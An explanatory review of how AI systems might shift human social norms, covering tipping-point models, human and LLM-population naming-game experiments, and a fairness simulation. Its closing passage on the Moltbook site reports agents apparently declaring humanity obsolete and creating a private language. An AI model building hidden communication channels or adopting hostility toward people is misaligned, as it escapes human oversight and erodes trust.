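# How AI systems could change human norms: pathways, evidence and conditions

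## What norms are and how machines could come to change them

*Social norm change* by Andrighetto, Gavrilets and colleagues (2024) defines social norms as the unwritten rules about what people ought and ought not to do. For example, people greet their colleagues in the morning and apologise when they are late, and they think less of those who don't. Until recently, people learned such rules from other people, in person or through books and broadcasts. Now many people also talk with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which have their own habits of wording, judgement and conduct. Researchers from physics, psychology, linguistics and philosophy have begun to ask whether those habits can become human norms.

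Much of the writing on AI and norms concerns rules for using AI, such as whether a scientist should declare that ChatGPT polished a paper, rather than how AI could change other norms. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, deals mostly with such rules, but adds that AI will probably take part in norm change of every sort because, unlike earlier technologies, it is proficient in human language. For example, AI could change how an apology between two neighbours sounds, even if neither is thinking about AI.

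### Habit, convention and social norm

On the escalators of the London Underground, people stand on the right and leave the left free for walkers. Take a passenger who stands on the right because she likes to hold the rail with her right hand. That is a habit. She would do the same on an empty escalator, and what other passengers do makes no difference to her. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) has tooth-brushing as its example: whole populations do it every morning, and nobody does it because the others do.)

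A convention is a shared way of doing something that people follow because others do. For example, a visitor from a city where people stand on the left of escalators soon moves to the right in London to stay out of the way, then goes back to the left at home. The philosopher David Lewis modelled conventions in 1969 as solutions to coordination games, which are situations with several workable arrangements where each person does best by doing what the others do. Once people have settled on one arrangement, nobody gains by leaving it, so it needs no enforcement.

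A social norm is a pattern of conduct that members of a group expect of one another and whose breach they disapprove of. For example, two friends on an Underground escalator would gain by blocking the left so they could ride side by side and talk, but the tutting behind them deters them. *What are social norms?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2026) uses the Underground to show how a norm can arise without anyone announcing it, and describes a typical sequence on a public staircase. At first people walk anywhere and collide. Then more of them keep to the left, others begin to count on it, and a convention forms. Later, keeping left and pushing aside people who block the flow take on a new meaning, that people ought to walk on the left. Not every norm develops this way. Neighbours at a meeting can, by nodding, create a norm against late noise in a minute.

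*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) draws a related distinction between descriptive norms, which are what most others do, and injunctive norms, which are what most others approve or disapprove of. A descriptive norm is a cue to what will probably work, while an injunctive norm carries the prospect of social reward or penalty. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of, but they can differ. When a crowd leaving a football match fills both sides of an escalator, the descriptive norm is briefly to block the left, although most of the crowd would still say that the left should be clear. Counting words in recorded speech or choices in a game measures what people do, but provides little evidence of whether anyone would mind if they did otherwise.

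Philosophers disagree about what a social norm consists of, and the disagreement matters once machines are involved. On Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Dietrich and Spiekermann object that beliefs alone cannot make a norm. They imagine a group whose members each independently dream that the others expect some behaviour, then wake up believing it and acting on it. The members have all the required expectations, but Dietrich and Spiekermann hold that there is no norm because nobody has communicated anything. On their account, a norm requires that enough members have let enough others know, if only by a frown or a nod, that they want the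 behaviour to be obligatory.

Chatbots could create something close to that dream by privately giving millions of people the same idea of good manners. If those people also believed that others were complying, Bicchieri's conditions might already hold. On the rival account, they would still have to start showing one another their approval before a norm existed.

### Why millions of people meet the same few models

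A language model is a very large neural network, a kind of adjustable mathematical function, that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of mostly human writing, so its predictions reflect the patterns in that writing. Then they adjust it further, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people compare the model's answers and the developers shift the model towards the kind those people prefer. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people can talk to. An AI agent is an AI system, usually a language model, that participates in an interaction, for instance as a player in a game or a member of an online discussion.

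Training a leading model takes rare talent and a great deal of energy, and Baronchelli notes that these bottlenecks have concentrated the most advanced research in a few private companies. Serving more users takes no new training, because copies of the same network can hold any number of conversations at once. ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than any internet service before it. A schoolteacher with an odd turn of phrase exposes perhaps thirty pupils a year to it, while a language model with the same habit exposes everyone who asks the right sort of question, on the same day and in every country where the service runs.

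Every copy of a model has the same underlying tendencies, although its replies vary with the question and usually with some built-in randomness. Models from different companies also resemble one another, because developers train them on overlapping text by similar methods. The similar starting tendencies that copies of a model, or models trained alike, bring to a task are called a shared prior. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who said that current models tend to provide "the average of what everyone wants". The paper argues that if AI companions are all alike in this way, they could nudge their users towards sameness too.

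### Cultural evolution and machine culture

Researchers who study cultural evolution define culture as information that people acquire from others, for example by teaching or imitation, and that can affect their behaviour. This includes norms, which *Machine Culture*, a short concept statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, lists among cultural innovations alongside institutions and technical know-how. Cultural evolution is the change of this information over time, and it has three parts. Variation is the existence of different traits in a population, such as several ways to apologise. Transmission is the passing of a trait from one person to another, often with losses or alterations. Selection occurs when some traits become more common than others because people adopt them at different rates.

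Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Culture*, illustrate variation, transmission and selection with examples from European history between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China brought new variation, the printing press changed transmission, and the revival of Classical ideals altered what people selected. They argue that intelligent machines now act on all three at once, and they define machine culture as "culture mediated or generated by machines". This definition leaves open whether AI agents have a culture of their own, and *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) advises against over-attributing human qualities to them.

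Generative models, which produce new text, images or other material, mainly add variation. A standard example is an armchair in the shape of an avocado, which the image generator DALL·E produced by combining two familiar things. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, went further from human precedent in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, when it played a move that it estimated a human player would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. Chatbots mainly affect transmission. They hold much of what people have written down. Somewhat like teachers, they pass it on in conversation and can distort it in the process. Recommender systems, the programs that rank posts and suggest films, add no new traits but affect which ones people see and keep. By suggesting whom to follow, they also change who learns from whom.

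Real products span these categories. A chatbot that answers a request for three ways to apologise generates variants, passes on old ones and leaves others out in the same reply. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as both a generator and a gatekeeper of culture, with consequences for how norms form. People also select among machines when they rate answers during training or switch from one product to another. Brinkmann and colleagues note that the effects of a bias on culture tend to grow as people repeatedly pass the material on, so even slight machine tendencies could matter.

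The Darwinian vocabulary has critics. *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) argues that people deliberately rework ideas as they think them through, so a theory built on the selection of random variants misses most of what creates culture. Even if that objection is right, variation, transmission and selection can still serve as headings for where a machine might intervene.

The framework leaves the direction of change open. Brinkmann and colleagues consider that a few dominant models could reduce cultural diversity, but also that each person's AI could match that person's outlook so closely that people lose a common picture of the world, which they call a "Tower of Babel". Machines might also slow change down. People who spend more of their social life with AI companions feel less pressure from other people, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* raises the possibility that a society's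 values could stop changing as a result.

### The pathways

A machine can influence manners only if people respond to it socially, and they do. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review a long line of research on people who apply politeness and reciprocity to computers despite knowing that they are computers. But people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return.

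The most direct pathway is copying, in which someone comes across a phrase or a judgement in a chatbot's answers and later uses it as their own. Where developers train AI on human judgements, copying can create a human–AI feedback loop, in which AI learns from people's judgements and people then learn from the AI's.

People may also conform in a mixed group, where people and AI agents interact. If several agents on a team call a thing by the same name, the human members have a practical reason to use that name too. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) examines whether such agents only amplify what the people were already doing or change what the group settles on.

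Spillover happens when people carry behaviour they practised with AI into later dealings with other people. A child who barks orders at an assistant that never objects may start barking orders at classmates. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) takes seriously both the worry that compliant machines could make cruelty seem normal and the hope that designers could build systems that help people practise considerate behaviour.

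AI could also change norms through writing. People who write with AI may carry its tendencies into their text, and Brinkmann and colleagues warn that AI copy-editing could erode the language of communities that are scarce in the training data. People who write for AI systems, such as those that rank posts or screen job applications, have an incentive to write what those systems rate highly.

Finally, people can adopt what machines discover, as when a player learns an opening that a program found. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) suggests that if people can pass such strategies on, they could produce cultural shifts that outlast the machines. If a strategy is too difficult for people to preserve, they might come to rely on the machine instead.

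### The chain of influence

Each pathway explains how a person could pick up a habit from a machine, but a norm requires much more than a habit. Suppose, for example, that AI assistants have an unusual way of apologising. Whenever they correct a mistake, or help a user to apologise for one, they end the text with the question "What would put this right?"

1. Machines share a habit that differs from people's. Nearly all the assistants' apologies end with the question, whichever company made the assistant, and few human apologies do. Without that difference nobody could tell the machines' influence from people carrying on as before.

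2. People meet it often. Marta, who works in an office, sees the question several times a week, in her assistant's replies and in emails that colleagues have drafted with theirs.

3. They take it up. Marta misses a deadline and types the question herself. (Had she only left it standing in a draft that the assistant wrote, the evidence would be weaker, because accepting a draft takes one click.)

4. They keep it when no machine is present. Marta forgets her brother's birthday, telephones him, and asks what would put it right.

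5. It reaches people who never met the machine. The brother has never used an assistant. He damages a neighbour's fence and asks the neighbour the same question, and the neighbour's children pick it up. From this point the spread can feed itself, since the prevalence of a norm is typically a key driver of its further growth, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) observes. Some theories add a threshold, the critical mass: the share of a group that must hold to a new convention before the rest go over to it.

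6. People come to expect it and disapprove when it is missing. "He said sorry, but he never asked what would put it right" is now a complaint. Until this step the question was a fashion or at most a convention. Przepiorka, Szekely and colleagues (2022), in *How Norms Emerge from Conventions (and Change)*, speak of conventions gaining normativity.

7. It survives any reaction against it. A newspaper columnist mocks the "robot apology", and for a while people drop the question in order to sound sincere. If they still resent an apology without it some years later, the norm has lasted. If the mockery sticks, leaving the question out may become the polite thing to do.

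Researchers need different evidence for different steps. Samples of machine output can establish the first step, and records of use can establish the second. For the third and fourth, an experimenter can let people work with an AI, take it away, and watch what they do next. For the fifth, researchers must follow a habit from person to person or use records of speech and writing across a whole population. For the sixth, they must ask people what they disapprove of or observe them disapproving. Establishing the seventh takes years.

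Not every norm would go through all the steps in order. A company could write the question into its customer-service manual, so that staff had to ask it long before anyone noticed its absence in private life. Baronchelli distinguishes norms that formal authorities impose, norms that informal institutions promote and norms that emerge spontaneously, and a machine habit could become a norm in any of these ways. Early ridicule might also stop Marta at the third step. People can also be wrong about what others expect. If each of them thinks that everybody else now insists on the question, they may all keep asking it while privately finding it silly.

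A machine habit can fail to become a human norm at any of the seven steps. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the one before it had, about one habit in twelve would get through (0.7^7 ≈ 0.08). The 70% is made up, but assistants have a great many small habits, and at those odds a hundred of them would produce about eight new norms. The real odds must vary a lot from habit to habit, since a turn of phrase is easy to adopt, whereas following a rule of conduct often means giving something up.

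## What mathematical models say about a minority of machines changing a majority of people

A habit learned from a machine usually has to replace an existing one before it can spread to people who have never used the machine. It is hard for one person to start that change. If one woman on a street starts asking "What would put this right?" while all her neighbours just say sorry, they find it odd, and she has good reason to stop.

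Critical-mass theory explains how a minority can still change the majority's convention. A committed minority consists of group members who keep to one convention whatever the others do. They occasionally convert someone, which makes the new convention slightly more common and the next person slightly easier to convert. If the minority is too small, converts return to the old convention as fast as new ones arrive. Once it reaches the critical mass, conversions outnumber reversions and the rest of the group follows. The minority needs only persistence, not wealth or authority, and copies of an AI assistant that share a habit could be very persistent.

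### An experiment on people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the theory on 194 people, recruited online and placed in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired the members of a group at random, showed both partners a picture of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. The face stayed the same throughout. Each partner earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own and their partner's answers and didn't know how large the group was. Even so, every group settled on a single name.

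Then the researchers' confederates, hidden among the players, all began typing a different name and kept typing it to the end. The new name was as ordinary as the old one ("Mary", for example), so the players' only reason to prefer either was to match each other.

In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other players on average were using the new name in the final round. In all five groups with 25% or more, a majority adopted the new name. Between 72% and 100% of the other players adopted it where the confederates' share was 25–27%, and all of them did at 31%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. The tipping point for this game lies somewhere between 21%, the largest minority that failed, and 25%, the smallest that succeeded. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25% as a universal figure.

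A later review, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), describes the confederates as computer bots, although the original paper calls them confederate participants. The difference hardly affects the arithmetic, since a bot could follow the same one-line script. But the players could not tell which partners were following a script, and they might have treated a known machine differently. The game also gave them no way to show disapproval, so the change was in a convention rather than a social norm.

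### A worked example

A small calculation shows where a tipping point comes from. Suppose a share *c* of a large group always uses a new convention. Everyone else recalls five random encounters and uses whichever convention was in the majority. If a share *p* of the group now uses the new convention, the chance that at least three of five encounters showed it is

B(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

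and the share in the next round is

p′ = c + (1 − c) × B(p).

At the start only the committed minority uses the new convention, so p = c.

With c = 10%, fewer than one in a hundred of the others happen to recall three or more examples, so the share rises from 10% to 10.8%, then to 11.0%, and stops there. With c = 25%, about one in ten of the others switch in the first round, and the share rises to 33%, then 40%, 49%, 61%, 78%, 94% and, in the seventh round, more than 99%.

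The threshold lies between 16% and 17%. A minority of 16% stalls with 23% of the group using the new convention. A minority of 17% succeeds, but it takes 28 rounds before more than half the group uses the new convention, whereas a minority of 25% takes four. With a 17% minority, use of the convention grows by less than one percentage point a round from the fourth round to the twenty-first, so anyone watching then could easily conclude that the change had failed.

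The threshold depends heavily on how much people remember:

| Encounters recalled | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 1 | any size |
| 3 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 16.5% |
| 7 | 19.9% |
| 9 | 22.3% |
| 11 | 24.2% |

Someone who remembers only one encounter copies the behaviour they saw in it. The committed minority never copies others, so its behaviour eventually prevails, however small the minority is. When people remember more encounters, a chance run of encounters with the minority influences them less.

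Centola and colleagues used nearly the same rule in their simulations and found a critical mass of 24.2% for a memory of twelve encounters and about 40% for a memory of a hundred. If a coin toss settles ties, twelve encounters give the same odds as eleven, so the example reproduces their figure. They estimated that a memory of 9 to 13 encounters best fitted the players' choices, and the rule then predicted about 80% of those choices correctly.

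The critical mass depends even more on how much evidence people need before they switch. If they recall five encounters but switch only when four showed the new convention, perhaps because they like the old one, the critical mass rises from 16.5% to about 40%. If two are enough, it falls to about 3%.

### Why published thresholds differ so much

*Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* cites earlier estimates of the critical mass ranging from 3.5% to 40%. Much of that range comes from differences in the kind of assumption varied in the example.

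Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, found a threshold of about 10% in a version of the naming game in which simulated people can hold two names at once. A speaker says one of the names she knows, and if the listener knows it too, both forget the alternatives. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) changes the model so that only the listener forgets, which lowers the threshold to about 7%. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) found that the threshold can lie anywhere between 10% and 40% when some people are more committed than others. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) includes a simulation on a real social network of 327 people in which one committed person (0.3%) overturned the convention. In that simulation, people talked in groups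 and did not always accept a name their group could have agreed on.

Xie and colleagues found that the time until everyone changes grows exponentially with population size when the minority is below the threshold, but only logarithmically when it is above. In a large population, a minority below the threshold would therefore eventually change everyone, but not within anyone's lifetime.

A committed minority can change a convention faster if its members move around. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates people on networks who each follow the majority of their neighbours. When the committed members stayed put, they had to make up roughly 25% of the population to change the convention. When they could swap places with neighbours, even rarely, the share needed fell about tenfold, and given enough time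 the new convention nearly always took over. Doubling the committed share cut the time to full adoption to roughly a third. An assistant on everyone's phone is present in every neighbourhood at once, so in this respect it is more like the moving minority than the stationary one.

### Machines that reward fairness

People give up nothing by changing a name once others have changed it, whereas sharing fairly usually means keeping less for oneself. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models whether a minority of machines could make a population fairer. The simulated people play the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share *p* of a sum worth 1. If the responder accepts, she receives *p* and the proposer keeps 1 − *p*. If she refuses, both get nothing. Each person has a usual offer *p* and a minimum acceptable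 offer *q*.

People learn by imitation. Person *i* copies person *j* with probability

1 / (1 + exp[σ(Wᵢ − Wⱼ)])

where W is a person's average payoff and σ is how strongly payoffs affect copying. If both earn the same, it is a coin toss; if j earns much more, i almost certainly copies j. Occasionally somebody tries a new strategy at random. Without machines, and with no knowledge of how partners behaved before, the population ends up with p = q = 0. People offer nothing and accept anything.

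The machines reward fairness in two ways. As responders, they accept an offer p with probability f(p) = 1/(1 + exp[θ(p_c − p)]), which is 50% at the cut-off p_c and rises more sharply there when the slope θ is larger. As proposers, they estimate the minimum q that each person will accept and offer that amount. A person therefore earns (1 − p)f(p) + αq from a machine, where α is the chance that the machine does not guess too low. Raising p can increase the first term, and raising q always increases the second. A person's total payoff weights the payoff from machines by γ, the share of that person's encounters that are with machines, and the payoff from other people by 1 − γ.

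The population can end in one of three states. In universal fairness, everyone offers and demands the same positive amount, which the machines' design determines. In universal selfishness, everyone's offers and demands stay at zero, as if the machines were absent. In the third state, fairness to machines only, people offer enough to satisfy machines but demand more than other people offer, so they trade only with machines. People in this version of the model can't tell who is a machine, so they make the same offer to everybody.

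To see what decides between these states, take a population where everyone offers exactly what everyone else demands. Someone who raises her offer loses a little with every human partner, who would have accepted less. She comes out ahead only if machines accept often enough to make up for it, which requires

(1 − p)f′(p) − f(p) > (1 − γ)/γ

where f′ is the steepness of f at her offer. If machines take part in 10% of encounters, the right-hand side is 9. With a cut-off of 0.25, no slope below about 50 can satisfy the condition, and at a slope of 50 the chance of acceptance jumps from 10% to 90% between offers of about 21% and 29%. If machines took part in half of all encounters, a slope of about 7 would do. So the rarer the machines, the stricter they have to be.

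Stricter machines are worse at shifting a completely selfish population, however, because a machine that almost always refuses an offer of 5% gives a completely selfish person no reason to move from 0% to 5%. Machines with a gentle slope of 10 would have to take part in about 62% of encounters to be sure of ending universal selfishness, and machines with a slope of 50 in practically all of them. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting point. When Cimpeanu and Stewart ran simulations from a grid of starting points, with machines in 10% of encounters, a substantial share ended in each of the three states.

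The cut-off also determines the size of offers in the "fair" state. With a cut-off of 0.25 and a slope of 100, these offers settle near 27%, well short of an even split. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 removes the third state, leaving only an even split and universal selfishness.

The model starts from p = q = 0, which is pessimistic because people in laboratories are usually much fairer. Its third state is still a warning for anyone who tests such machines, because the intervention would look like a success if they measured only how people deal with the machines.

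### One source with many listeners

Unlike a scattered minority, a chatbot service is a single source that talks to a great many people. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compares it to early broadcasting. The paper's 2026 version simulates this arrangement with a noisy voter model, in which people copy a random neighbour but occasionally change at random instead.

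Yakura and colleagues simulate 2,000 speakers, each with about six neighbours, who use one of two synonyms. At first, 10% of speakers use the favoured word. At each step, one speaker copies a random neighbour's word or, with a probability of 0.5%, picks a word at random, with a 10% chance of picking the favoured one. After 100 generations, the researchers add a hub that always uses the favoured word and is linked to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. For comparison, they run the same simulation with a speaker instead of the hub, who also always uses the favoured word but has only about six neighbours.

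The hub raised the word's use much more than the ordinary speaker did, including among speakers with no link to the hub. A rough calculation shows why. If the hub reaches 10% of speakers and is one of seven contacts for each of them, about 1.4% of all updates copy it. The random redraws, at 0.5% of updates, move the word's use back towards 10%. Ignoring clustering in the network, the two effects balance when about 77% of speakers use the word. Only 0.05% of updates copy the ordinary speaker, which gives a balance at about 18%. Clustering would probably lower both figures.

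This model has no critical mass because speakers copy one neighbour at a time, which is equivalent to remembering only their last encounter. So a source with enough reach can shift usage without first recruiting a quarter of the population. If speakers needed to hear a word from several different people before using it, as in the worked example, a single hub would count as only one of those people, so it would have much less effect.

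### When to attribute a change to machines

Researchers can run a simulated population with and without the machines, but they can observe only one history of a real society, where language and manners would have changed anyway. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) sets out conditions for distinguishing change caused by machines from change that would have happened without them. It describes a process it calls recursive semantic normalization, in which people and institutions repeatedly take up machine-generated wording, and that wording becomes part of the language they and others later draw on.

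Their framework is verbal rather than numerical. It starts with a bounded setting, such as apologies in a company's emails to customers. Researchers would need to know which wordings the machines propose, what standards people use to choose among them, how often people adopt one, and how long it stays in circulation. They would also need to estimate which wordings would have circulated without machines. The change attributable to machines is the difference between that estimate and what people write.

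It follows that even a large volume of machine text changes nothing unless people adopt it and keep using it. It also follows that machines can come to maintain a convention without changing it. If assistants draft most of the company's apologies in exactly the words that staff would have used, word counts will show no change. Only records of who or what drafted each email could reveal the machines' role.

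Liapis and Panagopoulos also describe gradual change that needs no tipping point. Suppose that each month a machine's usual wording permanently replaces 2% of people's remaining uses of other wording. Its share reaches about 22% after a year and just over half after three years, though no single month's change would attract much notice.

A machine explanation would be weaker if the change began before people adopted the machines, was just as large where few people use them, or vanished once a session with the machine ended. Even a lasting change in wording would be only a regularity until it acquired some mark of a norm. Liapis and Panagopoulos propose three: people correct departures from the wording, people expect one another to use it, or institutions write it into templates and style guides. They found no systematic evidence of any of these so far.

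### Assumptions that may fail

Machines may influence people less than other people do. Participants in the naming experiment lost money when they failed to match a confederate, whereas a chatbot understands an apology however its user words it, so the user has less reason to match the chatbot's wording. People may also discount what a machine does when they judge what is normal. Suppose machines account for 25% of encounters in the worked example, but people are only half as likely to recall an encounter with a machine as one with a person. Machines then make up about 14% of the encounters people recall, which is below the 16.5% threshold, so a change that would otherwise have spread through the whole group stalls.

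Deployed AI may also be less committed than the mathematical models assume. Developers replace their AI systems, and assistants often adopt a user's wording. When Yakura and colleagues needed a chatbot to use certain words consistently in an experiment, they instructed it never to repeat the other person's synonym. Committed minorities can also change AI agents' behaviour, as they did with whole populations of language models in an experiment cited by Shymanski and colleagues. If competing assistants have different habits, they may form several small minorities rather than one large one.

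Most of the models also leave out resistance. In the voter model, a speaker who hears a word more often uses it more often, but real people sometimes avoid a word because they associate it with machines. Yakura and colleagues found that podcast speakers' use of "delve", which early ChatGPT used often, rose and later fell back, while newer models dropped the word too. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) models a similar possibility for green behaviour, in which the same intervention can tip a norm, do little or provoke a backlash, depending on people's preferences and how burdensome the change is.

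The largest omission from these models is disapproval. Shymanski and colleagues list sanctions, values, authority and beliefs about what others think one ought to do among the things their model lacks, and the naming-game models lack them too. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, came closer to a social norm by penalising non-conformity. As players' preferences gradually shifted away from the established behaviour, each player had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the penalty for standing out. A threshold model predicted correctly in 96% of the experimental societies whether the norm would change. But when players set the penalty themselves, they set it too high, and harmful norms persisted. A machine can ignore such penalties indefinitely, but they may still deter the first people who would otherwise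 copy it.

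## Experiments with populations made up only of AI agents

The mathematical models assume that AI agents share a habit and keep to it. Researchers have tested this by observing groups made up only of AI agents. Some groups play simple games in a laboratory, where the experimenter controls everything the agents read. Others post on public websites without that control.

### The naming game

The naming game shows how a group can agree on a name without anyone in charge. Centola and colleagues' players, who had to name a face, played a version of it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with language models. A typical group had 24 agents, all copies of the same model.

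1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. It gives each of them the rules and a list of ten letters, which it shuffles every time.
3. It also gives each agent a record of that agent's last five turns: its own choices, its partners' choices and the points it won or lost. On the first turn the record is empty.
4. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, both gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
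5. The software adds the result to both records and picks another pair.

The instructions describe a game between two players and don't mention a group, so an agent has a reason to match its current partner but not to consider what the other 22 agents do. At the start, two agents choosing freely from ten letters match about one time in ten.

For all four models in the experiment, groups of agents settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got there within 15 population rounds, a unit that scales the number of pairings to the size of the group. The older Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly as groups of 24, and they could also agree when choosing from all 26 letters.

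### A bias that no single agent shows

In the mathematical version of the game, every letter is equally likely to win, but among the language models, some letters won far more often than others. Sometimes testing a single agent would have been enough to predict the winner. For example, when Llama 3 agents were given the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly opened with A, and their groups settled on A.

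The outcome was harder to predict in a game with just two letters, Q and M. On their first turn, agents of every model chose the two letters about equally often. Llama 3 agents, if anything, leaned slightly towards Q, choosing M in 2,435 of 5,000 trials. Yet all 40 Llama 3 groups settled on M, as did all 40 Llama 3.1 groups and 36 of the 40 Llama 2 groups. If each group had been equally likely to settle on either letter, the chance of all 40 groups choosing the same one would have been below one in 500 billion.

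The effect was weaker in other cases. Groups of Claude agents split 26 to 14 in favour of M, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve. Groups of Llama 3 agents choosing between F and J split 24 to 16, which could easily be chance.

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the way agents responded to mixed results. Agents almost always repeated their letter after matching their partner and almost always switched after failing to match. Neither reaction favours a letter, and choices were still balanced on the second turn. The bias appeared on the third turn. Agents that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. Agents with the opposite history went back to Q only 45% of the time. Across all the likely histories, agents chose M on 56% of third turns. They then met M more often, matched on it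 more often and therefore repeated it more often, until Q disappeared. A version of Llama 3.1 without the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant also developed a bias, so that fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation.

This matters for the first step in the chain of influence, which requires machines to share a habit. If two companies each set up a group of Llama 3.1 agents to play this game, both groups would almost certainly end up with M without any contact between them. Someone who noticed M in both groups might wrongly conclude that it had spread from one to the other. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would see no preference.

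The first step also requires the habit to differ from people's. The experiment is less helpful here because no human groups played the Q and M game. Flint Ashery and colleagues think the collective bias may be unique to language models and call for tests on people.

### How many committed agents it takes

Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other letter. The table shows the smallest number of added agents that made the rest of the group switch.

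| Model | Agents in group | Needed to replace M with Q | Needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Claude's groups tipped at about the same share as Centola and colleagues' human players. The other models' groups ranged from dropping Q without any outside pressure to keeping M until two-thirds of their members were against it. The models are hard to rank because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three turns instead of five, and a shorter memory lowers the critical mass in the worked example above. The comparison between the two directions is sounder because only the letters change. For three of the four models, the groups gave up Q more easily than M.

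Centola and colleagues could not have found such a difference, because they deliberately used equally ordinary names. Most real conventions are not so evenly matched. An office might drop a clumsy sign-off as soon as a few people stop using it, but keep a pleasant one for years despite competing alternatives.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used four other models to measure the critical mass for every pair in several sets of conventions. For some pairs, a few per cent of the group could bring about a change in one direction, while the reverse change needed well over half. A convention could also be hard to replace with one rival but easy to replace with another. The critical mass therefore depends on both conventions, and testing a convention against a single rival can make it look more stable than it is.

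A group may therefore reach a convention it would have resisted by first adopting an intermediate one. For example, an office where everyone writes "Sorry for any inconvenience" might reject "What would put this right?" but accept "Sorry, how can I help?", and a year later find the question it rejected natural. Among the AI agents, however, fewer than one in ten of these two-step routes needed less commitment in total than the direct change. Flint and colleagues also cite a recent study of people which suggests that a halfway practice can ease the move away from an old norm but may then become entrenched itself.

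The critical mass also varied with group size and stabilized only in large groups. The percentages in the table, which come from groups of 24 and 48, may therefore not hold for thousands of agents. The four models date from 2023 and 2024 and differ so much from one another that their figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents worked anything out together. Language models are trained on decades of social science writing about coordination games, so the agents could be reproducing a known outcome. To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up resembled any existing theory. Most recognised a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer predicted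 how the whole game would end. They also object that agents in the simulation keep only the word they last matched on, which makes further matches on that word likely whatever the model does.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, also asked the models whether they were playing against one person or a whole population. The models always answered that there were two players. The textbook advice for a two-player game is to stay with the first option that works. In a group of 24, agents who followed this advice rigidly would get stuck, because different pairs would have settled on different letters. The advice also wouldn't lead a group to abandon an established letter when a minority kept choosing another, but several groups did so. It can't explain why M kept winning either, because it treats all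 letters alike.

The reply is convincing about which letter wins and how groups change their choice, but less so about agreement itself. A model that has learned in training to repeat successes and switch after failures already has most of what it needs to reach agreement. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that prior knowledge can spoil other experiments. When they tried the ultimatum game informally in early 2024, most models wrote that they had based their choices on the published literature.

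Barrie and Törnberg point out that people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games. The origin of the machines' habit may not matter much for its influence on people. A user who picks up a phrase from an assistant gets the same phrase whether the model learned it from a textbook or from other agents. But the origin does matter for predicting what happens next. A habit that comes from training will appear wherever the model runs and may vanish with the next version, while a habit that agents pass to one another can differ from place to place and could survive a change of model.

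### Moltbook and the people behind the agents

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a site like Reddit where AI agents post in themed forums, comment and vote. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a software framework that wakes them every few hours to look at the site and decide whether to write something. Each agent's owner can give it a personality in a text file. Within days, agents had apparently founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared humanity obsolete and begun creating a private language. In an opinion essay, *The Mores of Machines*, Dias (2026) concluded that "AI culture is here" and that nobody had designed it.

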